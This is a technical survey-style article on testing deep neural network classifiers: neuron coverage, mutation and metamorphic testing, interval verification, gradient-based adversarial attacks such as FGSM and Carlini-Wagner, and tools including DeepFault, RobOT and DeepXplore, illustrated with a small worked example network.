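# Testing deep neural networks: coverage, adversarial and mutation methods from 2017 to 2020

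## What it means to test a neural network

A deep neural network (DNN) is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "truck", by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, without anyone writing down rules for it to follow. Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and looking for wrong outputs.

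Developers usually test a neural network by holding back some labelled examples from training and counting how many it gets right. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, object that a randomly chosen test set contains few or no rare situations. They cite a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer, partly because the system failed to recognise a white obstacle against a bright sky. From 2017 on, software engineering researchers tried to find such cases with techniques they already used on ordinary programs: code coverage, fuzzing, differential testing and mutation testing. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) collected 144 papers in the field, 85% of which had appeared since 2016.

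Many of these techniques try to maximise a measure such as the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Such a measure may not be related to faults, and much of the later debate in the field is about whether it is.

### Layers, weights and activations

The simple units are neurons. A neuron takes the values of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. In the notation of Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, neuron $l$ of layer $k$ computes

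$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_{h} w_{k-1,h,l}\, v_{k-1,h}, \qquad v_{k,l} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{k,l}) = \max(0, u_{k,l}).$$

The value $v_{k,l}$ is the neuron's activation for that input. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common activation functions, keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers choose the number of layers and neurons, and training sets the weights and biases. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A classifier normally has one output neuron per class and picks the class with the largest output.

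Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

$$o = 10h_3 - h_1 - h_2.$$

With two classes a single output is enough: the answer is class A if $o$ is positive and class B otherwise. Four inputs give these values:

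| Input | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $o$ | Class | Gradient of $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | A | (9, 11) |
| b | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | B | (−1, 1) |
| c | (0.2, 0.9) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | A | (11, 9) |
| d | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A | (9, 11) |

Since $h_1 + h_2$ is the distance between the two inputs, the network outputs A when the inputs have a large sum and are not too far apart.

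The last column gives the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which is how fast $o$ changes when each input value alone rises slightly. At a, the neurons $h_1$ and $h_3$ are positive and $h_2$ is zero, so $o$ reduces to $10(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - (x_1 - x_2) = 9x_1 + 11x_2 - 10$. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 therefore raises $o$ by 0.11. At b, only $h_1$ is positive, so $o$ is $x_2 - x_1$. The weight of 10 on $h_3$ does not affect the gradient here, because ReLU is flat wherever its sum is negative. A search that climbs the gradient from b moves towards equal inputs, where $o$ reaches 0, and stays in class B, even though a larger sum of inputs would produce class A.

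Training also uses gradients, but different ones. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes training as computing the gradient of the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are, with respect to the weights, and then changing the weights. A tester keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

### Testing ordinary software

Take a function from a calendar program that decides whether a year is a leap year:

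```
def leap(y):
    if y % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if y % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return y % 4 == 0
```

A test suite is the set of inputs on which the tester runs the program, such as the years 2023 and 2024. An oracle is whatever the tester uses to decide whether an output is wrong; here a printed almanac is enough.

Code coverage measures how much of the program the suite has run. Testing the years 2023 and 2024 runs three of the five lines in the body, since neither year is divisible by 100. Adding 1900 and 2000 brings statement coverage to 100%. A coverage criterion is any rule that lists what a suite must exercise and measures how much of it the suite has exercised. A suite cannot find faults in lines it never runs, so low coverage is good evidence that the testing is inadequate. High coverage is weaker evidence that the program is correct. Huang and colleagues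 call it arguable whether full statement coverage ensures correct behaviour, and say its value lies in the confidence it gives users.

Mutation testing shows that a suite with full coverage can still miss faults. The tester puts a small fault into a copy of the program, called a mutant, and runs the suite on it. Suppose the mutant has 200 in place of 400 in the second line. The four years above give the same answers in the mutant as in the original program, so the suite misses the fault despite its full coverage. The year 1800 exposes the fault, because the original program correctly returns False and the mutant returns True. The mutation score is the share of these inserted faults that a suite detects.

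Fuzzing chooses test inputs less deliberately. To test a program that opens image files, a fuzzer takes a valid file as a seed, changes bytes at random, opens the result in the program and checks for a crash. Many fuzzers also keep any altered file that makes the program run code no earlier file had reached, and alter it further. Crashes serve as the oracle, so testers don't have to specify the correct output for each file.

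Two other techniques can be used when the correct output is unknown. One is differential testing, which runs several systems for the same task on one input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Compilers are the standard example. If two of them translate the same well-defined program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is at fault. Zhang and colleagues report that Alebiosu and colleagues applied the method to learning algorithms, finding 16 faults by comparing 7 implementations of the naive Bayes classifier and 13 by comparing 19 implementations of k-nearest neighbours. Differential testing cannot detect a mistake that all the versions share.

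A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, the value of sin(1) is hard to work out by hand, but sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), so a tester can compare two outputs of the same program without knowing the correct value of either. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, give sin(−x) = −sin(x) as another relation. Satisfying such relations is necessary but far from sufficient for a program to be correct, since a program that always returns 0 satisfies both.

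### Why the methods do not transfer directly

The leap-year function's rule is written in its code, whereas a network's rule is in its weights. The code that runs the small example network multiplies, adds and applies ReLU in the same order for every input. Pei and colleagues conclude that statement coverage is meaningless for DNNs, because any single input can run every statement. Branch coverage does not help much. If the programmer writes ReLU as a shared function with an "if" in it, input b alone takes both branches, since $h_1$ has a positive sum and $h_2$ a negative one. The suite {b} then has complete code coverage even though it has never produced class A. For this reason DeepXplore (2017), the tool that began the work on DNN testing, counts neurons instead of the lines of code that older tools count.

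The oracle is a harder problem. Huang and colleagues define an error as an input on which the network and a human choose different classes. Taken literally, this definition requires a person to classify every test input. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often pay outside firms for labels, and Ben Braiek and Khomh describe manual labelling as slow, expensive and prone to error. A generator may produce a hundred thousand new images, all of them unlabelled. Developers cannot write a full specification instead. Pei and colleagues argue that doing so for a self-driving car would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

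So researchers borrowed the two techniques that work without known answers. A differential test compares the outputs of several networks trained for the same task. A metamorphic test might change a photograph's brightness slightly and check that the class stays the same. In the small network, c is a with its inputs swapped, and $o$ is 0.3 for both. If the order of the inputs has no meaning in the task, the network passes this test, though both answers could still be wrong. If the order does have meaning, the relation is invalid and violating it would prove nothing. Deciding which relations are valid requires knowledge of the task. Zhang and colleagues describe false alarms as rare in ordinary testing but prevalent in machine learning, and they attribute this to the difficulty of getting reliable oracles.

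The oracle that requires the least work reuses existing labels. If a person has labelled a as class A, the tester assumes that every input within some small distance of a is also class A. If that distance is 0.02 in each coordinate, the point (0.88, 0.18) lies within it. This point gives $h_1 = 0.7$ and $h_3 = 0.06$, so $o = -0.1$. The network therefore puts it in class B, and the tester has found a failure without any new label. An input deliberately altered in this way is an adversarial example. The property under test is local robustness, meaning that the class stays the same throughout a small region around an input. Huang and colleagues tie every testing approach in their survey to this property. This restricts testing considerably, because such an oracle cannot be used to judge inputs that are far from all the labelled ones.

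It is also less clear what a failure means. One wrong answer from the leap-year function shows that the function has a bug. A classifier comes with an error rate, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly define its correctness as a probability, which testers estimate on $m$ labelled inputs as

$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}\big(h(x_i) = y_i\big),$$

the share of inputs $x_i$ for which the network's answer $h(x_i)$ matches the label $y_i$. One more misclassified photograph barely moves this figure. It does not lead to a faulty line either: the cause may be in the training data, in the code that trains the network, or in the software library underneath. When papers on DNN testing report thousands of "errors", they usually mean wrong or inconsistent outputs. Thousands of those may come from one underlying weakness.

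### Testing and verification

Testing looks for failures, but some may remain even when it finds none. Verification tries to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a stated region. An exact verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample.

If each coordinate of the point a can change by up to 0.02, class B occupies about 3% of the resulting square, in the corner where both inputs are lowest. Twenty random points from the square will all miss that corner slightly more than half the time. If the allowed change is only 0.01, $h_1$ lies between 0.68 and 0.72 throughout the smaller square, $h_2$ is 0, and $h_3$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The output therefore cannot be lower than 10 × 0.08 − 0.72 = 0.08. Because the output is always positive, every point in the smaller square belongs to class A, which sampling could not prove because the square contains infinitely many points.

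This calculation is interval arithmetic, which Pei and colleagues use in their verifier ReluVal. The lower bound it gives is never above the true minimum, but it can be well below it. In the smaller square, the true minimum is 0.1 and the bound is 0.08, because the method treats $h_1$ and $h_3$ as if they could reach their worst values independently. With an allowed change of 0.014, the class still never changes, but the calculation gives a lower bound of −0.008, which is too low to prove this. ReluVal tightens the bounds by keeping track of formulas as well as ranges, and by splitting the region into smaller pieces and repeating the calculation on each.

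Proving that a neural network has a given property can take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues note that verification problems can be NP-hard even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. In their 2020 revision, they describe verifiers as working either on small networks or with approximations. Testing every input is rarely feasible either. In an example from Pei and colleagues, an image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 pixels, and changing each pixel by at most one grey level yields at least $2^{784}$ different images.

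A proof also covers only the region around the input it checks, so the result for a does not apply to d. It shows that the class is constant around a, but not that the class is right. If a really belongs to class B, the verifier has certified a region where the network is consistently wrong. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their tools check individual inputs and their surroundings, and that they can only hope the guarantees generalise to other data from the same source.

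### How surveys of the period divided the field

Three surveys reviewed this research while it was still new, and they differed in scope. Huang and colleagues, who revised their 2018 text in 2020, reviewed 202 papers covering verification, testing, adversarial attack and defence, and interpretability, the study of why a network gives the outputs it does. Zhang and colleagues covered machine learning in general and sorted their papers by testing step, by the property under test, by the component that might contain the fault, and by application. About 120 of the 144 papers they covered dealt with supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and only one tested reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Wang and colleagues, writing in Chinese, reviewed 92 papers on test metrics, input generation and oracles.

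The three papers classify mutation testing differently. Zhang and colleagues treat it, like coverage, as a measure of a test suite's adequacy. Huang and colleagues give it a separate heading because it alters the network, while coverage and input generation do not. Wang and colleagues put it under input generation, although they admit that strictly speaking it generates no inputs.

There is more disagreement over whether adversarial attacks, the algorithms that search for adversarial examples, count as testing. Wang and colleagues count them as one of the two main ways to generate test inputs. In their account, coverage-based methods target the network's internal states, while attacks directly target a wrong output. Huang and colleagues separate attacks from testing because, they argue, an attack provides no clear evidence of assurance for certifying a network. Yet their comparison of testing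 methods lists adversarial attacks as the source of test inputs for several coverage criteria.

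## Adversarial attacks used to generate tests

Papers on DNN testing routinely use a handful of adversarial attacks, both to generate test inputs and as baselines for new tools. Each attack starts from an input with a known label and searches nearby for a point that the network classifies differently. The three usual measures of distance are $L_\infty$, the largest change to any one coordinate; $L_2$, the straight-line distance; and $L_0$, the number of coordinates that differ. In the small network of the previous section, the move from a = (0.9, 0.2) to (0.88, 0.18) has an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.02, an $L_2$ distance of about 0.028 and an $L_0$ distance of 2.

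### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss for the true label $y$, $\theta$ the fixed weights, and $\epsilon$ the size of the change. The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

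Suppose a has the label A and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. A standard loss for class A is $J = \ln(1 + e^{-o})$, which grows as the output $o$ falls. At a, $o$ is 0.3 and $J$ is 0.554. The gradient of $o$ is (9, 11), and the chain rule multiplies it by −0.426 to give the gradient of $J$, about (−3.8, −4.7). Both signs are negative, so

$$x' = (0.9, 0.2) + 0.02 \times (-1, -1) = (0.88, 0.18).$$

This is the class B point from the previous section, where $o$ is −0.1 and $J$ has risen to 0.744. FGSM finds it with one gradient calculation, but random sampling could easily miss it.

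The step lowers $o$ by 0.02 × (9 + 11) = 0.4. For a linear function of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, the same step changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. Because an image can have thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixel values from 0 to 1 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Networks of that kind misclassify about 1% of the unaltered digits.

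One long step can miss if the gradient changes along the way. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N, y))\big\}.$$

The clipping function keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and in the range 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one grey level and took 20 steps for $\epsilon = 16$.

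BIM can still miss a failure within the permitted region. For example, suppose the network puts b = (0.6, 0.1) in class B and each input may change by up to 0.2. The gradient of $o$ at b is (−1, 1), so both FGSM and BIM end at (0.4, 0.3), where $o$ is −0.1 and the class is still B. But the region also contains (0.8, 0.3), where $o$ is 0.5. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised in 2017, takes the same kind of steps from random starting points inside the region. The two inputs add up to more than 1 in about 4% of the region around b. The neuron $h_3$ is active there, so a run that starts in that part reaches (0.8, 0.3) and finds the failure.

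### Changing few pixels, or changing them as little as possible

The saliency-map attack (JSMA), from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, makes large changes to a few pixels. It aims at a particular wrong class $t$, using the derivatives of all the class scores with respect to each pixel. In the version that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out, the algorithm considers pixels in pairs $(p, q)$. With $Z_j$ as the score of class $j$ before the network converts scores to probabilities, it computes

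$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i} - \alpha_{pq}.$$

For each pair of pixels, $\alpha_{pq}$ is the pair's effect on the target class and $\beta_{pq}$ is its combined effect on all the other classes. Among pairs with $\alpha_{pq} > 0$ and $\beta_{pq} < 0$, the algorithm picks the one with the largest $-\alpha_{pq}\beta_{pq}$ and changes both pixels. It repeats this until the class changes or it reaches its pixel limit. Papernot and colleagues report a 97.10% success rate on MNIST, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average. The search over pairs becomes impractical for large images. Carlini and Wagner estimate that it takes $2^{36}$ operations per step on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

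Carlini and Wagner's own attack treats the search as an optimisation problem. Its $L_2$ version minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the score of the target class overtakes the others, and $\kappa$ sets how large a lead to aim for. The algorithm searches over $w$ instead of $x'$, because the tanh expression always produces pixel values between 0 and 1. A binary search finds a small $c$ that still changes the class. This costs much more than FGSM: in comparing versions of the objective, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value. They also built $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ versions, and compared them with the older attacks on 1,000 test images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10,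 a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives their results for wrong target classes chosen at random, with the average size of the change and the success rate:

| Attack | Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $L_\infty$ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| BIM | $L_\infty$ | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_\infty$ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
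| JSMA, better of two variants | $L_0$ | 45 (100%) | 58 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_0$ | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) |

A weak attack can give a tester false confidence. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image tested. Adversarial examples still existed for the protected networks, but the earlier attacks missed them because the networks produced such large scores that the gradients those attacks relied on rounded to zero in floating-point arithmetic.

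### The borrowed label

All these attacks reuse the seed's label as their oracle, on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter the true class. Goodfellow and colleagues, who train on such inputs, compare the procedure to "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

How safely we can assume that a changed image keeps its correct label depends on $\epsilon$, the size of the change. Goodfellow and colleagues first justify this assumption with changes smaller than the precision of an 8-bit image, which should not affect a sensible classifier's output. Their MNIST experiments use a much larger change, a quarter of the full range. They argue that people can still read the digits because they are practically black and white, but that argument would not apply to photographs. Huang and colleagues note that a larger $\epsilon$ makes an attack succeed more often but may make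 the change more visible. When Kurakin and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to 128 on ImageNet, accuracy under FGSM fell almost to zero, but even people could no longer recognise the images, so a wrong answer on them is not evidence of a fault. They kept $\epsilon$ at 16 or below in their remaining experiments.

A numerical distance is also a poor substitute for human judgement. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it. A single extra stroke can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7 while changing few pixels, so a small $L_0$ distance does not guarantee the same label. Shifting the whole digit sideways by two pixels keeps its label but produces a large distance on all three measures, so the oracle does not cover that case. In their work on JSMA, Papernot and colleagues altered a blank image until the network reported each digit in turn. The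 results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly looked like the target digits, so the network was right to report them.

### Searching over image features

The attacks described so far need the network's weights to compute gradients. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, search for adversarial examples using only the network's outputs. They first run SIFT, an image-processing algorithm that uses no neural network, to find distinctive spots in the image, each with a position, size and strength. Bell-shaped distributions around the spots, weighted by strength, together give the probability of choosing each pixel.

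Wicker and colleagues set up the search as a game in which one player picks a spot in the image and the other sets a nearby pixel to the top or bottom of its range. The game ends when the class changes or the image is too far from the original. The reward is 1 divided by that distance, so smaller changes score higher. In the experiments the two players cooperate. A Monte Carlo tree search plays many random games to the end, records the average reward after each opening move, and favors moves that have done well or that it has seldom tried.

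On 1,000 random images from each dataset, with a one-minute limit per image, Wicker and colleagues' search changed an average of 14.1 pixels for MNIST and 9 input values for CIFAR-10. They compared these figures with 8.5 and 5.8 for Carlini-Wagner, and 17 to 25 for JSMA. The comparison is rough because they took the figures for both other attacks from Carlini and Wagner, who had tested different networks. The CIFAR-10 units also differ, since Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, while Wicker and colleagues count its three colour values separately. Wicker and colleagues calculate that the 5.8 could be as high as 17.4 when counted their way.

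Their more striking experiment used a traffic-light network that had won a public competition with over 90% accuracy on dashboard-camera images, each of which has 37,632 input values. Changing an average of 4.85 values changed the network's answer, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. In a second run, Wicker and colleagues took the 500 images that the network had not classified as green and got it to classify all of them as green, changing an average of 3.23 values. The altered pixels can be plainly visible, but nobody would mistake a red light for a green one because of a white dot, so the altered images can fairly safely keep their original labels.

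The method also guarantees, in theory, that a complete search that finds no failure around the seed proves there is none. This holds if the network's confidence cannot change faster than a known rate, because checking a fine enough grid of images then also rules out failures between the grid points. In practice, the search cannot be complete, since Wicker and colleagues estimate roughly $1000^{20}$ game states even for small images. A follow-up, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), instead computes upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest failure.

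### DeepFault and suspicious neurons

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, start from failures the network already makes. Fault localisation in ordinary software ranks lines of code by how often failing tests run them and passing tests do not. DeepFault does the same with neurons. For each hidden neuron it counts the failures with the neuron active ($a_f$) and inactive ($n_f$), and the correct answers with it active ($a_s$) and inactive ($n_s$). One of three formulas, all taken from software debugging, turns the counts into a suspiciousness score:

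$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\frac{a_f}{a_f + n_f}}{\frac{a_f}{a_f + n_f} + \frac{a_s}{a_s + n_s}}, \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{(a_f + n_f)(a_f + a_s)}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{a_f^{3}}{a_s + n_f}.$$

Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 images, and a neuron is active for 8 of the 10 failures and 18 of the 90 correct answers. The neuron's Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. A neuron that is active for every image scores 0.5.

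DeepFault then alters correctly classified images to excite the $k$ most suspicious neurons. It averages the gradients of those neurons' activations with respect to each pixel and changes the pixel accordingly, by at most 10% of its range. Eniser and colleagues compared this with exciting randomly chosen neurons, on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the accuracy of four of the six networks on the altered images, with $k = 10$; lower accuracy means more failures.

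| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | $D^*$ | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 neurons | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 fully connected layers of 128 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 fully connected layer of 512 | 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

The ranking clearly matters on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the result depends on the formula, and $D^*$ does no better than chance.

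These results don't establish Eniser and colleagues' conclusion that the suspicious neurons have badly trained weights. DeepFault computes the scores separately for each class, so a neuron that is active when the network misreads a 3 may just respond to the shape of an 8. Exciting it would push a 3 towards "8" even if its weights were good. A more direct test would be to retrain those neurons and check whether the errors disappear, but the paper does not do this. *DeepLocalize* (2021), a debugging tool, points out that DeepFault looks for training faults in a finished network and does not address mistakes in the network's structure.

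### From single failures to robustness

An attacker needs only one failure, preferably as close as possible to a given input, so attacks are not built to find the many different failures across the input space that a tester wants. Every point in the class B corner of the square around a is an adversarial example, so an attack could return a thousand of them that all expose the same weakness. A 100% success rate is also little help in identifying the inputs the network handles worst, though the size of the change needed is more useful. These limitations are one reason testing researchers turned to coverage and later measured how much of it adversarial inputs achieve.

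*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes robustness the goal of testing, so a good test is one that improves the network after retraining. It defines a network's empirical robustness as its accuracy on adversarial examples that a stated attack makes from a validation set. RobOT generates tests, retrains the network on them and repeats until robustness reaches the user's target.

To find such tests, RobOT scores each input by its first-order loss (FOL). For a test $x'$ made from seed $x_0$ under an $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, the score is

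$$\mathrm{FOL}(x') = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x J(x')\|_1 - \langle x' - x_0,\; \nabla_x J(x') \rangle.$$

This score estimates how much further the loss could rise if the search continued within the permitted region. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the unaltered input a scores 0.17. The point (0.88, 0.18) scores 0 because the FGSM step has already gone as far as it can. For $L_2$ limits, the paper uses $\epsilon\|\nabla_x J(x')\|_2$ and drops the second term. The proof in effect centres the permitted region on the test instead of the seed, so this version measures only how steep the loss is, not how far the search has gone.

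The selection strategies choose retraining inputs with a mixture of FOL scores, either half from each end of the range or an even spread across it. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested both on four image datasets and compared them with DeepGini, which prioritizes inputs on which the network is least certain. The FOL strategies produced more robust networks in almost every comparison. The team also built a fuzzer around FOL and compared it in 20-minute runs with ADAPT, a tool designed to increase neuron coverage. ADAPT generated more tests, an average of 17,864 compared with 13,667, but retraining on them raised robustness by 34.17%, compared with 51.1% for the FOL tests.

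This comparison probably favours RobOT. The robustness score is based on FGSM and PGD, which search for inputs that increase the loss, and FOL measures how far that same search has progressed. Wang, Chen and colleagues themselves report evidence that such a score can be too narrow. They retrained networks on FGSM and PGD examples and tested them on inputs from three coverage-guided tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. Accuracy was on average 19 to 26 percentage points lower than on the attacks' own examples, and on CIFAR-10 the retrained networks classified fewer than one in five of the tools' inputs correctly. The team concludes that adversarial attacks alone do not provide enough variety.

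## DeepXplore: neuron coverage and the search for disagreeing models

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) was an attempt to find more varied failures than attacks do. It counted how many of a network's neurons the tests had activated and used differential testing to detect errors. The search tries to increase coverage and find disagreements between models at the same time, because disagreements found without regard to coverage might all have the same root cause, and high coverage alone might expose few errors.

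### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test suite. For a suite $T$ and a set of neurons $N$,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists\, x \in T,\; \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}.$$

The small example network has three hidden neurons. With a threshold of 0, input a activates $h_1$ and $h_3$, and b activates only $h_1$, so the suite {a, b} has a coverage of 2/3. Input c activates $h_2$, so adding it brings coverage to 3/3.

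The formula printed in the paper has "for all $x$" where this one has "there is an $x$". That must be a slip, because in the surrounding text a neuron counts as covered as soon as any input activates it. Under the printed formula, adding tests could never raise coverage. The set {a, b} would have a coverage of 1/3, since only $h_1$ is active for both inputs, and {a, b, c} would have a coverage of 0.

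Pei and colleagues count active neurons because earlier research suggested that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input. If so, the active neurons indicate which of the network's learned rules an input has used. To check this, they compared the neurons that pairs of images activated in LeNet-5, a 268-neuron network for handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. This shows that activations carry information about the class, as expected in any working classifier, but it doesn't show that inactive neurons are connected with mistakes.

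The paper's motivating example is a network that mistakes a clown's red-nosed face for a car. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Random photographs will rarely include such a face, so ordinary testing will miss the error. A suite containing one ordinary face and one red car activates both neurons, so it gets full neuron coverage for them. But no image in the suite activates them together, and the error depends on that combination.

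Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising $t$ from 0 to 0.25 lowers the coverage of the suite {a, b, c} from 3/3 to 2/3, because $h_3$ never rises above 0.1. A threshold of 0 is useless for activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose output is always above 0, because a single input would cover every neuron. In their later overview, Pei and colleagues list choosing a reasonable coverage measure for such functions as an open problem. *DeepXplore*'s successors also objected to reducing a neuron's behavior to one number, a limitation that *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) notes.

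In some experiments, Pei and colleagues first rescale the activations in each layer so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This makes layers comparable, but a weaker activation can end up with a higher rescaled value. At input a, the hidden activations 0.7, 0 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 0.14. At the point (0.55, 0.50), the activations 0.05, 0 and 0.05 become 1, 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.75, the second input covers $h_3$ and a does not, even though a activates $h_3$ twice as strongly before rescaling.

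Pei and colleagues used that threshold to compare neuron coverage with code coverage. Ten random test inputs ran every line of the Python code for all 15 networks they studied, but covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. They conclude that neuron coverage is a much better measure of a test suite's thoroughness than code coverage.

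The result for code coverage is unsurprising, and the comparison only weakly supports neuron coverage, since many other quantities would also grow as tests are added. The paper's results on three PDF malware detectors give some reason to doubt the measure. The ordinary test set already reached 100% neuron coverage on these detectors, yet DeepXplore started from files in that set and found hundreds of inputs on which the detectors disagreed.

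### The search

DeepXplore needs several trained models for the same task and a supply of seeds, which don't have to have labels. For each seed it checks that all the models choose the same class, $c$. It then picks one model $j$ at random and tries to change the input so that $j$ abandons class $c$ while the others keep it. At the same time it tries to activate a neuron $n$, chosen at random from those that no saved test has activated. The quantity to maximise is

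$$\mathrm{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$. A larger $\lambda_1$ puts more weight on lowering the confidence of model $j$, and a larger $\lambda_2$ puts more weight on coverage. The search repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input.
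2. Adjust the gradient so that the changed input will still be realistic.
3. Move the input along the adjusted gradient by a step of size $s$.
4. Run the models. If $j$ now disagrees with the others, save the input as a test, record the neurons it activates and take the next seed. If not, pick an inactive neuron again and return to step 1.

DeepXplore goes round the list of seeds as often as necessary and stops when neuron coverage reaches the user's target.

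Suppose there are three models, $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.1. The models give the seed's class probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the last of these from model $j$, and the chosen neuron has an activation of 0. The objective is

$$0.90 + 0.85 - 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.95.$$

After some steps the probabilities are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, and the neuron's activation is 0.4. The objective has risen to

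$$0.80 + 0.70 - 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 1.24.$$

All three models now give the class a lower probability, but $j$'s has fallen the most. The neuron accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.29 increase. If the task has two classes, $j$ now gives the other class 0.70, and DeepXplore saves the input. With ten classes, 0.30 could still be $j$'s highest probability, and the search would then continue.

The neuron term can contribute even less to this search than the example suggests. At b in the small network, $h_3$ is on the flat part of ReLU, so its gradient is zero. The term therefore can't guide the search toward activating $h_3$, whatever the value of $\lambda_2$, and the neuron can turn on only as a side effect of the search for disagreement. With a threshold above 0, an uncovered neuron may already be slightly active, and then the term does help. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0 in their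 main count of disagreements.

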